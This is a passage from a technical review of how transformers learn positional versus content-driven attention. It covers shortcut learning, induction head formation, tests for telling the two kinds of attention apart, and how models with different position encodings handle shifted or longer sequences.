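| Fixed, with the correct rows and columns | 0.98 |
| Fixed, sinusoidal, treating the grid as one line | 0.78 |

A model with no position information scored 0.33, so vectors with a starting scale of 2 were barely better than none. Models that started with small vectors also developed attention patterns closer to those of the model with the correct rows and columns. Across starting scales, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on new puzzles.

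Ito and colleagues explain the result with a finding from simpler networks. A network with large starting weights can fit its training data without changing its internal representations much, so it tends to memorise. Small starting weights force it to build a structure that suits the task.

Large initial position vectors may be a second reason, because the position-position term in the attention score grows with the square of their length. Ignoring LayerNorm, raising their initial scale from 0.2 to 2 makes this term a hundred times larger. The model then starts with strong, random biases toward certain positions, and it may learn to work around them instead of removing them. Ito and colleagues did not measure the score terms separately, so this remains an inference.

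With Adam, accuracy dropped slightly at a scale of 0.1, so a smaller scale is not always better. Plain gradient descent generalised better than Adam at scales of 0.01 to 0.1, which suggests that the optimizer caused the drop.

### A positional shortcut that training later displaces

Positional attention that appears early in training does not always last. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to predict whether the sum of five numbers between 0 and 19 is odd or even. They made the first number's parity match the sum's in a fraction $r$ of the 16,384 training examples, so that the first number alone often gave the right answer.

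They then tested the models on 2,048 examples in which the first number always gave the wrong answer. A model that relies on the first number scores close to 0% on this test, while one that adds up all five scores 100%. Chou and Hoang counted a run as successful if it reached 100% at any check during 15,000 passes through the training data. Each setting had 30 runs:

| Model | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.7$ | $r = 0.9$ |
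|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 3% | 23% | 7% |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3% | 33% | 3% |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 0% | 53% | 67% |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0% | 67% | 77% |

A stronger shortcut made the two-layer models more likely to learn the true rule. In the two-layer, two-head model at $r = 0.9$, the attention weight on the first position peaked at an average of 0.671 and had fallen to 0.307 by the time a run succeeded. The model had therefore learned the positional shortcut and then largely replaced it. The size of the drop varied widely between runs, and the later weight had a standard deviation of 0.353.

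Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut helps by making most of the training data easy. Once a model has learned the shortcut, the examples that fit it have almost no loss and so produce almost no gradient. The exceptions, which are 10% of the data at $r = 0.9$, then produce most of the further learning. Chou and Hoang compared the gradients from the two groups on a companion task, where the shortcut was the largest number instead of the first. In two-layer, two-head models at $r = 0.9$, the gradient from the exceptions ended up about 17 times as large as the gradient from the other examples.

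Another explanation fits the same success rates. At $r = 0.5$, no single number gives any information about whether the sum is odd, so a partly trained model gets almost no useful feedback. When the first number is informative, the model gets useful feedback for learning which numbers are odd, which it also needs to apply the full rule. The experiments show that the fading shortcut correlates with success, but they do not distinguish between the two explanations, and Chou and Hoang leave direct interventions to future work.

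Results from a version with three possible answers, based on the remainder after division by 3, are consistent with both accounts. Two-layer, two-head models never succeeded when the first number matched the answer at the chance rate of about one third. They succeeded in 90% of runs when it matched half the time, and in 93% when it matched 15% of the time. An informative first number therefore helped even when it usually differed from the right answer.

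The one-layer models mostly kept using the shortcut at $r = 0.9$. Chou and Hoang suggest that the shortcut and the true rule compete for the same weights in a single layer, while a second layer leaves room for both. This explanation does not fit the task with three answers and the largest number as the shortcut, where the best one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs and the best two-layer model in only 27%.

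The one-layer, one-head model also never concentrated its attention on the first position, where the average peak weight was 0.100. It seems to have stored the shortcut mostly in its embeddings, so a positional shortcut doesn't have to appear as a bright column in the attention pattern.

On the companion task with stronger weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), 21 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs reached 100% at $r = 0.9$, but 15 of those 21 later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut.

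### Tasks that require positional attention

Training should settle on positional attention when a task defines the relevant tokens by their positions alone. *InfoFlow* (2026) describes an experiment in which a one-layer, one-head transformer with learned position embeddings had to output the sum of the first three tokens in a sequence. An extra token at the end collected the result. After training on 50,000 sequences, this token gave an attention weight of 1/3 to each of the first three positions and 0 to all the others, whatever the tokens were.

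Even when every useful pattern is positional, a model does not learn them all at once. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, trained one-layer models on sequences in which each token depends on the 12 before it. These 12 positions form three groups of four, which influence the next token by different amounts. The ideal solution uses three heads, one for each group.

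All three heads started with even attention. By training step 60, they all concentrated on the most influential group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head concentrated on a different group. The heads separated only after the model had learned the strongest signal. In a simplified version whose heads started out identical, they never separated, and the model learned only the first pattern.

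With smaller training sets, the models completed fewer stages of this process. With 600 samples, for example, the model attended to the first two groups and gave little weight to the third. Scarce data favours position over content in the model of Cui and colleagues, and it favours the strongest pattern here, where all the patterns are positional. Both results fit a more general tendency to learn the most easily detected signal first.

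### The positional step in an induction head

In an induction head, attention to the previous token is part of the correct solution rather than a shortcut. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) reports sharp positional attention in the first layer of all three kinds of model it compares. One is a standard transformer with learned embeddings, LayerNorm and feed-forward networks, so the pattern doesn't depend on a simplified design.

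The circuit combines this positional step with content matching, so it can be used to test whether models learn position before content, but the results conflict. Muşat and colleagues proved that the positional step is learned last in a simplified two-layer model, which is given $N$ pairs of items and labels and must output the label of a repeated item. The model first learns to output the labels that attention retrieves, then to match the items, and finally to attend from each label to the item before it.

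This order is possible because untrained attention already carries some useful information. At the start of training, each position attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions. The average at the last position includes the correct label, so the model can begin by learning to output it. The average at each label includes the item just before it. Under the causal mask, later positions average over more tokens, so an item has more weight at its own label than at any later position. The second layer can therefore start to match content before the first layer has learned to attend by position. Once matching works, the gradient for the positional step becomes strong and the first layer learns that step quickly.

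The trace is weaker in a longer context. Muşat and colleagues proved that the time until the whole circuit appears grows with the square of $N$, the number of pairs.

However, this result does not rule out the repetition argument, because the simplified model has no fixed position vectors. Each sequence gets new random ones, and only the relation between an item's vector and its label's vector stays the same. The model therefore lacks the repetition that could give position an early advantage in training.

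The experiments by Bietti and colleagues are a better test because they used random position vectors that stayed fixed throughout training. Their two-layer model read sequences of 256 characters in which certain trigger characters were always followed by the same character within a sequence, but that character could differ between sequences. By freezing parts of the model for the first 300 steps, the researchers found that it had to learn the output weights before either attention layer could make progress. After that, content matching in the second layer was easier to learn without the positional step than the positional step was without content matching. Fixed position vectors were therefore not enough to make the model learn the positional step first.

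Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, proved that a different two-layer model learns in the opposite order. Its feed-forward network first learns which earlier tokens matter, then each first-layer head settles on one relative position, and finally the second layer learns to compare content. The first layer uses only relative positions by design, so content cannot compete with position there. Reddy's in-context classification model fits neither order, because both kinds of attention appeared together.

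This work does not establish a general rule that position is learned first. In the tasks Kawata and Cui study, positional and content-driven attention are competing ways to lower the loss, and an early advantage for one can keep the other from developing. In an induction head, by contrast, the two steps make each other more useful, so the order depends on which step can make progress while the other is still weak.

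The data also affects how fast each part develops. Bietti and colleagues found that the circuit took longer to form when the triggers were fewer, were rare characters, or changed from sequence to sequence. They attribute the delay from changing triggers to slower learning of the attention weights, since the second layer has to recognise more characters.

The first layer learned to attend to the previous token much faster at the first 64 positions than at later ones. Bietti and colleagues think this is because the model needs only the first occurrence of each trigger, which usually comes early in the sequence. With absolute position embeddings, a previous-token head can therefore work well at the start of a sequence while its entries for later positions are still largely untrained.

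## How to tell positional attention from content-driven attention

A single heat map often doesn't show whether attention is positional or content-driven. In the first layer, computing positional kernels, removing individual score terms, and running the model on position vectors alone can answer much of this question. Tests that change the input, split up the model's internal vectors, or override the attention pattern also work in later layers.

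### Averaging a head's pattern over many inputs

The simplest test is to run the model on many sequences, average the head's attention pattern over them, and measure how much the individual patterns differ from the average. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, used this to find heads whose patterns they could fix partway through training to save computation. For $N$ sequences of $T$ tokens, their variance score is

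$$V = \frac{1}{(N-1)\,T^2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i,j}\big(a^{(n)}_{ij} - \bar a_{ij}\big)^2,$$

where $\bar a_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$. A score of zero means that the head attends in the same way on every input. The average is also the fixed pattern with the smallest squared error, so $V$ measures how badly the best fixed pattern describes the head.

Variation in a head's attention pattern across texts is the evidence for whether it attends by position or by content. Averaging over texts leaves only a function of position, even for a head that follows tokens. For example, if a head always attends to the most recent verb, its pattern averaged over thousands of texts would fall smoothly with distance and look much like a positional kernel.

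Positional averages can be very stable even when a model's behaviour depends on content. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that the same words passed through every position and word choice was not confounded with position. At each layer they measured how much each position contributed to the prediction of the next word. In GPT-2 and three other models, the profiles for eight natural texts and a scrambled one correlated above 0.99. But each profile averages over all the words in a text, which hides differences between words. Through most layers, recent positions accounted for a larger share of the importance of function words such as "the" than of nouns and verbs.

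Squared differences also understate the effect of content in heads that spread their attention thinly. Suppose one head puts all its weight on one of two tokens, depending on the text, and another spreads its weight evenly over half of 1,000 tokens, with the text determining which half. In both heads, content moves half of the attention away from the average pattern, but the squared differences in one row add up to 0.5 for the focused head and only 0.001 for the diffuse one.

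Li and colleagues found this bias in language models they trained at the size of GPT-2 small. They compared the quarter of heads with the lowest variance to other heads in the same layers. The low-variance heads gave 19% of their attention to the most recent 64 tokens, while the others gave 41%.

The KL divergence between each row and its average avoids the problem. It is $\log 2$, or 0.69, for both heads in the example. Yet when Li and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads and continued training, perplexity rose by 1.07% when they chose the heads by KL divergence and by 0.67% when they chose them by variance. Variance is therefore the better measure for choosing which heads to freeze. But a head can be easy to freeze just because its attention is diffuse, so KL divergence is more suitable for deciding whether content changes where a head attends.

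A bright column in a heat map can mislead in a similar way. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, found that the patterns in the later layers of an image transformer shrink to a few vertical lines, because nearly every position attends to the same few image patches. They modelled this by adding a term to the score that depends only on the attended token:

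$$s_{ij} + b_j, \qquad b_j = x_j w.$$

The vector $w$ is learned, and $b_j$ changes with the image. The term $b_j$ plays the same role as the GPT-2 score term that pairs the query bias with the attended token. A vertical line shows that the head ignores the current token, but telling whether it also ignores the attended token requires comparing different inputs.

### What an untrained model already does

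A causal model's attention weights depend on position even before training. A head that attends uniformly gives each available token a weight of 0.1 from position 10 and 0.001 from position 1,000, so its weights correlate strongly with the current position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that weights depend on absolute position even with rotary embeddings, which encode only relative distance. This is because the softmax denominator sums more terms at later positions.

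The remedy is to compute the same statistic on randomly initialised copies of the model. With the usual small starting weights, attention scores are close to zero, so every head attends almost evenly and its pattern hardly changes between inputs. Every head in an untrained model would therefore pass the low-variance test. Low variance in a trained head is evidence of a learned preference only if the head's average pattern also differs clearly from the untrained one.

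Later layers also need this baseline. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that vectors at nearby positions tend to be more similar than vectors at distant positions, in both trained and untrained models. A probe that recovers position from these vectors may therefore be detecting a side effect of the architecture.

A probe's accuracy on an untrained model, the baseline, can be surprisingly high. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with GPT-2 small's design on strings from artificial grammars, in which symbols form units and units form larger units. They then trained probes to predict which type of unit each symbol belonged to. On one grammar, the probes were 100% accurate for the largest units below the whole string in the trained model and 92.8% accurate in an untrained one. For the smallest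 units, the accuracies were 99.7% and 67.5%. Without the baseline, both results would look like equally strong evidence of learning.

### Splitting activations into position and context

Beyond the first layer, averaging has to separate position from content. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do this by writing the vector at position $t$ of sequence $c$ as

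$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average over all sequences and positions. The position mean $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all sequences, minus $\mu$. The context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in sequence $c$, minus $\mu$. The remainder is what is left after subtracting these three terms.

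For example, suppose one coordinate has the values 6 and 10 at the two positions of one sequence, and 2 and 4 in another. The global mean is 5.5. Relative to it, the position means are −1.5 and 1.5, and the context means are 2.5 and −2.5. For the first value, the global, position and context means add up to 6.5, so the remainder is −0.5.

The context mean describes a whole sequence, mostly its topic, and the remainder contains information about the individual token. Both are content, so a researcher separating position from content has to group them together. Each attention score then splits into the familiar four terms, with $\mathrm{pos}$ in place of the position vector and $\mathrm{ctx} + \mathrm{resid}$ in place of the token vector.

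Song and Zhong applied the split to models with different position schemes. The table compares the strength of the position part along its strongest direction with that of the full vectors, after subtracting the global mean. The figures are averages over layers on web text.

| Model | Position scheme | Relative strength of the position part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned absolute | 0.84 |
| BERT | learned absolute | 0.78 |
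| BLOOM (a multilingual language model) | ALiBi | 0.30 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | rotary | 0.14 |

In GPT-2, the position part occupies only about 11 dimensions and is nearly at right angles to the context part, so the two interfere little. A large position part does not by itself make attention positional, because a head's query-key matrix may give the position dimensions little or no weight.

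Splitting attention scores into position and content terms explains patterns in GPT-2's induction heads that look alike on a heat map. The position-position term accounts for most of the attention to neighbouring tokens. The content-content term accounts for attention to earlier copies of the current token and to the tokens just after those copies, so heads with these two patterns find their targets by matching tokens rather than by memorised distance.

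Position and content can be hard to separate in toy tasks because some tokens may always occupy the same position. In three-digit sums such as "123+456=", the plus sign is always the fourth token, so its content is included in the average at position 4. The analysis then attributes the head's attention to position, even though the plus sign's content may be causing it. Inputs that break this link, such as random tokens, help separate the two. Song and Zhong found that a position part with similar geometry persists when the models read random tokens, which supports the view that the position part is not just an average of typical words.

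The shape of the position part is less useful as a check. It is a smooth curve, often a spiral, in the language models, but it was visibly broken up in a four-layer transformer that Song and Zhong trained on addition. The ten lowest frequencies explained only about half of the similarity between that transformer's position means, compared with more than 99% in GPT-2.

Averaging can also misclassify positional information as content. For example, an induction head may rely on a copied position vector. The copied position differs from text to text, so averaging blurs it and leaves most of the vector in the remainder. The content-content term can then include comparisons between positions. Song and Zhong acknowledge that they did not study the remainder thoroughly.

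They also set the global mean to zero when they split the scores. Keeping the mean is safer in practice, because the term $\mu M\,\mathrm{pos}_t^\top$ gives each attended position a fixed score, just as the query bias does.

### Subtracting the average for each distance

A strong preference for nearby tokens can hide a weaker response to content. To uncover it, Allen-Zhu and Li computed each head's average attention weight at every distance and subtracted it:

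$$B_{ij} = a_{ij} - \bar a(i-j).$$

Allen-Zhu and Li's models used absolute embeddings, but their attention depended mainly on relative distance. After the researchers subtracted the effect of distance, tokens that end a grammatical unit still received extra attention, especially from other tokens that end a unit. The excess was largest for the nearest such token. They compare this to dynamic programming, which parses a long string by joining the results for shorter pieces.

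They also trained models with restricted attention, which gives an independent estimate of how far position alone can go. One version used weights that depended only on relative distance, and another took plain averages over windows of different lengths. On the hardest grammar, they measured the KL divergence between the true probabilities of the next symbol and each model's predictions, where lower is better:

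| Attention | Divergence from the true probabilities |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, absolute embeddings | 0.00455 |
| Fixed averages over windows | 0.00112 |
| Distance only | 0.00093 |
| Ordinary, rotary embeddings | 0.00060 |
| Ordinary, relative positions | 0.00043 |

Attention based only on distance beat ordinary attention with absolute embeddings, but it did not beat ordinary attention with a relative position scheme. Responding to content therefore helps on this task, and the subtracted patterns also suggest this. Still, a model can do much of the task without responding to content.

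Subtracting the average attention weight at each distance does not remove the effects of absolute position. For example, a head that attends evenly to every position up to the current one gives a weight of 0.1 at a distance of five from position 10, and 0.01 at the same distance from position 100. If the average covers only these two positions, it is 0.055, and subtracting it leaves 0.045 and −0.045, even though the head does not respond to content. Anything more common near the start of a string would then seem to attract attention. Subtracting a separate average for each pair of positions avoids this but requires more data.

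The test is also distorted because it subtracts the effect of position from that of content, or vice versa, while softmax multiplies them. Suppose a head triples the content factor of any token that ends a unit. If the positional kernel gives a nearby token a weight of 0.3, tripling its factor adds 0.26. For a distant token with a kernel weight of 0.003, it adds only 0.006. The excess falls with distance even though the head boosts unit endings equally everywhere. This could account for part of the preference for the nearest unit ending. Dividing by the average weight, or comparing scores before softmax, would test that preference more fairly.

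### Swapping tokens

If two earlier tokens trade places, positional attention stays where it was and content-driven attention moves with the tokens. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turned this idea into a definition. Fix the current token, and let $t_{kj}$ be the score that token $k$ would get at position $j$. The scores on the actual input are $t_{11}, t_{22}$ and so on. A head acts positionally on this input if

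$$t_{kj} = t_{jj} \quad \text{for all } j, k,$$

so that replacing the token at a position makes no difference. It acts symbolically, their word for content-driven, if

$$t_{jk} = t_{jj} \quad \text{for all } j, k,$$

so that moving a token makes no difference.

They proved that a head can come close to both only if its attention is nearly uniform over the earlier tokens. To get from the score of token $j$ at its own position to that of token $k$ at its own position, first replace token $j$ with token $k$, then move token $k$ to position $k$. The first step changes the score by $t_{kj} - t_{jj}$, which is small if the head is nearly positional. The second changes it by $t_{kk} - t_{kj}$, which is small if the head is nearly symbolic. If both changes are small, any two scores on the original input must be close together. Averaged over randomly chosen $j$ and $k$, this becomes

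$$\mathrm{Var}(t_{jj}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,(t_{kj}-t_{jj})^2 + \mathbb{E}\,(t_{jk}-t_{jj})^2.$$

For instance, if both terms on the right are 0.01, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.14, and a score one standard deviation above another gets only about 15% more weight.

When the score for a fixed query is the sum of a positional score and a content score, as in the earlier expansion, the swap test's first term is twice the variance of the content scores, and its second is twice the variance of the positional scores. The test therefore measures the same spreads that determine whether position or content controls the head.

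For real models, Urrutia and colleagues swap blocks of text and use attention weights instead of scores. They average the weights in each of the two swapped blocks, which gives one pair of averages before the swap and one after, and compare the pairs by cosine similarity. The positional score compares the new pair with the old pair in the same order, and the symbolic score compares it with the old pair reversed. Swaps between blocks with very different weights count for more.

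Suppose the last position gives three earlier tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first and third tokens trade places. If the weights stay put, the pair at the first and third positions is still (0.7, 0.1), and its cosine similarity with the old pair is 1. If the weights follow the tokens, the new pair is (0.1, 0.7), and the similarity is

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.7}{0.7^2 + 0.1^2} = \frac{0.14}{0.50} = 0.28.$$

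| Type of attention | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Content-driven | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Equal parts of both | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Attention weights are never negative, so neither score can fall below zero, and even the lower score is often well above it. If the swapped tokens had weights of 0.5 and 0.4, a purely positional head would have a symbolic score of 0.98. A high score therefore means little unless it is compared with the other score. Cosine similarity also ignores the total attention on the two tokens. If a swap reduced both weights to a tenth of their former values, the positional score would still be 1, although most of that attention had moved to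 other tokens.

Urrutia and colleagues tested a two-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family on prompts with 256 statements such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Symbolic behaviour dominated when the answer was in the first statement, but positional behaviour gradually became dominant as the answer moved towards the end. Because a head's scores depend on the input, giving it a general label requires many prompts.

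With absolute embeddings, the vector that attention receives includes the position vector. Moving the whole vector moves its position information too, so even a purely positional head would seem to follow the tokens. In the first layer, the researcher can avoid this by swapping the token vectors and leaving the position vectors in place. For later layers, one option is to swap the input tokens and run the model again. This also changes the information that earlier layers have added about the tokens' surroundings, so a content-driven head may not follow a swapped token exactly. Another option is to swap only the content part from Song and Zhong's decomposition.

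The swap test can also give a different result from averaging, because it holds the current token fixed. Urrutia and colleagues describe a task in which the last token is a number and the model must output the symbol at that position in the list. A head that solves it attends to position 3 when the last token is 3 and to position 7 when it is 7, whatever symbols are there. The head is completely positional in the swap test, but its attention pattern varies widely across inputs. Grouping the inputs by their last token before averaging would show the positional rule.

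### Freezing the pattern

A researcher can test whether a model needs a head's attention to respond to the input by replacing the head's pattern with a fixed one and measuring the loss in performance. Hassid, Peng and colleagues did this with pretrained language models in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022), replacing input-dependent attention matrices with constant ones. They reasoned that a model that relies heavily on attention should then perform much worse. Li and colleagues cite the result among several in which fixed patterns replaced learned ones with little loss.

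A frozen head still passes on the value vectors of the current tokens, but it can no longer choose among them by content.

Li and colleagues froze the heads of a 144-head model one at a time, halfway through training. Freezing a head generally raised perplexity more if its attention varied more between inputs (rank correlation 0.72). For the 36 heads with the lowest variance, freezing one raised perplexity by an average of 0.058%. Those increases add up to about 2%, but freezing all 36 together raised perplexity by 5.1%. Several heads can evidently compensate for one another, so a negligible effect from freezing one head does not show that the model could do without content-driven attention in all of them.

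After further training, the increase in loss from freezing those 36 heads fell to 0.67%, because the rest of the model had adapted. In a comparison of different freezing times, freezing a quarter of the heads at the end of training raised the loss by 8.2%. Loss measured after further training shows whether a model can work with fixed attention patterns, which is a different question from whether it currently depends on changing ones. To find out what a trained head does, researchers should measure the loss immediately after freezing it, before the other weights are trained further.

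The result also needs a comparison with removing the head altogether, because freezing a useless head doesn't hurt performance, whatever its pattern. Li and colleagues intervened on half of the heads and then continued training on the same amount of text. Perplexity rose by 2.50% when they froze the low-variance heads and by 3.03% when they removed them, so the frozen patterns were still useful. It rose by 3.63% when they froze randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, so the choice of heads also mattered.

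Freezing attention at its average for each pair of positions tests whether it is positional. Adler and colleagues instead use an average for each pair of token types, so the frozen attention still depends on which tokens are present. Early in the training of Pythia, a family of language models, replacing every head's attention in this way left the loss unchanged at sizes from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The replacement started to raise the loss around when induction began. This result shows that early attention made little use of the wider context, but not that it was positional.

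Average loss can hide a rare but important function. For example, a head might respond to content only when a name recurs, so freezing it would barely change the loss on ordinary text. Testing it on prompts with repeated names would be more informative.

### Testing an unknown head

It makes sense to begin with the cheap tests and use their results to choose the interventions:

1. Average the head's pattern over varied inputs of the same length, and compute the KL divergence from the average. Repeat this on several untrained copies. If the pattern is nearly uniform on every input, the swap test cannot tell the two kinds of attention apart.
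2. Swap tokens that receive very different weights, on inputs where no token is tied to a position. Report the positional and symbolic scores together, and repeat the test with different current tokens.
3. Split the scores into position and content terms, exactly in the first layer and by averaging in later ones. Compare how much each term varies across the attended positions. Shifting the position indices while keeping the text the same then separates absolute from relative preferences.
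4. If position dominates, compare the weights with the average for each pair of positions to look for a weaker response to content.
5. Freeze the head at its average pattern, then remove it, and compare the two losses on the task of interest and on ordinary text.

The first four steps show where the head attends and why, but not whether the result affects the model's output. A head may place 95% of its attention on the previous token while its value vectors add almost nothing to the output. Rahimi and colleagues measured contributions to the prediction because raw attention weights are an unreliable guide to them. Conversely, a small content-driven part of a mostly positional head can matter a lot if the few tokens it picks out determine the answer.

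If removing the head hurts performance but freezing it does not, the model depends on the head's output but not on its response to content. If both hurt performance, the response to content matters too. If neither does, other heads may supply the same information, and the researcher has to freeze or remove the heads together to find out.

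## What happens when positions shift or sequences grow longer

Absolute position embeddings tie what a head has learned to particular indices. If the same text starts at position 101 instead of position 1, the head receives different position vectors. If the text is longer than anything in the training data, some of its position vectors may still have their random initial values.

### The shift test

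The shift test adds the same number $k$ to every position index, leaving the tokens, their order and the distances between them unchanged. With $k = 100$, "dog bites man" moves from positions 1 to 3 to positions 101 to 103. The researcher then compares the attention scores and outputs with those of the unshifted run. Because relative positions stay the same, this test separates the effect of absolute position from that of relative position, while swapping tokens separates the effect of position from that of content.

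In the first layer, again without LayerNorm and biases, the content-content term is the same in both runs. The other three terms change the score by

$$\sqrt{d_h}\,\Delta s_{ij} = e_i M (p_{j+k} - p_j)^\top + (p_{i+k} - p_i) M e_j^\top + p_{i+k} M p_{j+k}^\top - p_i M p_j^\top.$$

The architecture does not force this sum to be zero, and *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that for generic weights it is almost never exactly zero. The proof sets no minimum size, however, and softmax cancels any change that is the same for every attended position. If a term rises by the same amount at each position, a shift adds one constant to the whole row of scores and leaves the attention weights unchanged. The rising term in GPT-2 comes close to this. A model with absolute embeddings can therefore become nearly insensitive to shifts, but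 only if training happens to produce the right vectors and weights.

With rotary embeddings the scores cannot change. The shifted query and key receive the rotations $R_{i+k}$ and $R_{j+k}$, and

$$R_{i+k}^\top R_{j+k} = R_{(j+k)-(i+k)} = R_{j-i}.$$

With rotary embeddings, shifting every position by the same amount leaves the first layer's attention scores unchanged. Rotary embeddings add nothing to the residual stream, so the second layer receives the same vectors as it did before the shift, and the same is true of every later layer. The shift doesn't affect ALiBi either, because its penalty depends only on $|i-j|$.

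### Shifts in pretrained models

In 2022, when most large language models still used absolute embeddings, Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested the effect of shifting positions in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings*. They first used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and checked whether a model gave the grammatical sentence the lower perplexity. Shifting reduced accuracy sharply in GPT-2, OPT and BART, but much less in RoBERTa, which fills in blanks using context from both sides. In GPT-2, more than 70% of the sentences had their lowest perplexity with no shift.

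On six other language tasks, most results for OPT models got worse when positions were shifted, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples. The effect was inconsistent across prompts, many of which did best at a shifted position. Larger models, up to 30 billion parameters, were more affected than smaller ones.

These models had seen sentences at many positions, because training packs several sentences into one long input. But in training a token at position 101 always had 100 tokens before it, and in the shift test it may have none. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models with a causal mask do worse because the mask and the position vectors then give conflicting information.

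In their version of the test, they kept a start token at the first position and shifted only the rest, because this improved every model's results. Larger shifts therefore also widened the gap between the start token and the sentence.

Zhang and colleagues shifted every position index by 16, 64 or 256 in four models with absolute embeddings and four with rotary ones, and measured how the attention scores changed. With absolute embeddings, the largest change in a first-layer score was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest score. The most likely next token changed at 14% to 87% of positions, and perplexity rose by a factor of 1.2 to about 870. With rotary embeddings, the scores changed only by rounding errors.

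They then gave 33 pretrained models 3,000 short problems each, such as copying words, adding numbers, closing brackets and looking up a value in a list. The twelve models with absolute embeddings were versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, the five with ALiBi were versions of BLOOM, and the sixteen with rotary embeddings included Pythia and Qwen2.5. The table shows the change in accuracy when every index increased by 256:

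| Arithmetic | 12 absolute models | 5 ALiBi models | 16 rotary models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | fell by 0.13 to 0.52 | changed by at most 0.0003 | changed by at most 0.0003 |
| 16-bit | also fell | fell by 0.007 to 0.033 | changed by at most 0.022 |

The last cell leaves out the smallest Pythia model, which got almost nothing right in 16-bit arithmetic even without a shift. ALiBi's losses in 16-bit arithmetic grew to between 0.28 and 0.36 at a shift of 1,024. BLOOM's code adds a penalty based on the absolute position of the attended token. This is mathematically equivalent to using the distance, but the rounding error grows with the index, so a relative encoding can depend on absolute position in practice.

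Shifts like these occur in ordinary use, for example when a server pads short prompts on the left and counts the padding as positions. The protection did not hold in a control experiment where Zhang and colleagues left the first part of each prompt in place and moved only the rest, which widened the gap between the two parts. Accuracy changed under all three encodings, by up to 0.44 at a gap of 64. The extra gap in the 2022 experiments may therefore explain some of the losses there.

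Part of the loss in GPT-2 may also come from the missing first position vector. When every index increases, no token receives that vector, and GPT-2's attention sink depends on it almost entirely. This would explain why keeping a start token in place helped in 2022. Repeating the test with and without that vector would show how much of the loss comes from disrupting the sink and how much from heads attending to the wrong positions.

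### Position vectors that training never reached

A shift within the training range at least uses position vectors that training has adjusted, but a longer sequence may use vectors that it hasn't. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) give a short proof of why in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*. If no training sequence has more than 16 tokens, the vector for position 17 is never used during training, so the loss doesn't depend on it and its gradient is always zero. The vector keeps its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay, so it contains no information about the task.

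The training data therefore leaves behaviour at new positions undetermined. In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) worked out the consequence for a head that uses only position. Suppose the head trained on 20 positions and must find the previous token from position 30. Nine untrained positions, 21 to 29, come before it. If their vectors are random and the highest score falls on one of them, each of the nine is equally likely, so the head is right with probability 1/9. In simulations, the highest score fell among these nine only about 30% of the time, and the head found the right token in 3.4% of cases. Some weights would have worked by luck, but training could not select for them.

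Singh and colleagues measured the effect on a copying task. Their main model had one layer and one head, trained on sequences of 8 to 16 random tokens, and had to output the second-to-last token. With absolute embeddings, accuracy fell from 1.00 to about 0.07 as soon as sequences exceeded 16 tokens, compared with 0.05 for guessing. The head attended to a fixed position inside the training range, whatever the sequence length. Several repairs after training, including stretching the table of vectors over the longer range and reusing the last trained vector, left accuracy at chance.

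A more realistic model had two layers, four heads, feed-forward networks and LayerNorm. At every position it had to output the token three places back. After training on at most 16 tokens, it had these accuracies on 48:

| Position scheme | Accuracy at length 48 |
|---|---|
| Rotary | 1.00 |
| Learned absolute | 0.37 |

The model with absolute embeddings stayed accurate on the first 16 positions and dropped to chance on the other 32. The first 16 contribute about 0.33 to the overall accuracy, and lucky guesses on the others can account for the remainder.

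Rotary embeddings have a milder weakness at new lengths. The right token keeps its score, but its attention weight falls because the softmax divides attention among more tokens. In the one-layer model, accuracy with rotary embeddings fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48.

### Which rules carry over to longer sequences

How absolute and relative schemes compare depends on the task, because tasks that require looking a fixed distance back favour relative schemes. Han and colleagues therefore compared several kinds of target. They fitted the positional scores of a single head at length 20, applied the same formula to longer sequences, and counted how often the highest score at a new position fell on the right token. The absolute version reused the vector of the last trained position for every later position.

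| Target | Rotary | Learned absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | always right | never right |
| First token | right at 80% of new positions at length 30, 4% at length 512 | always right |
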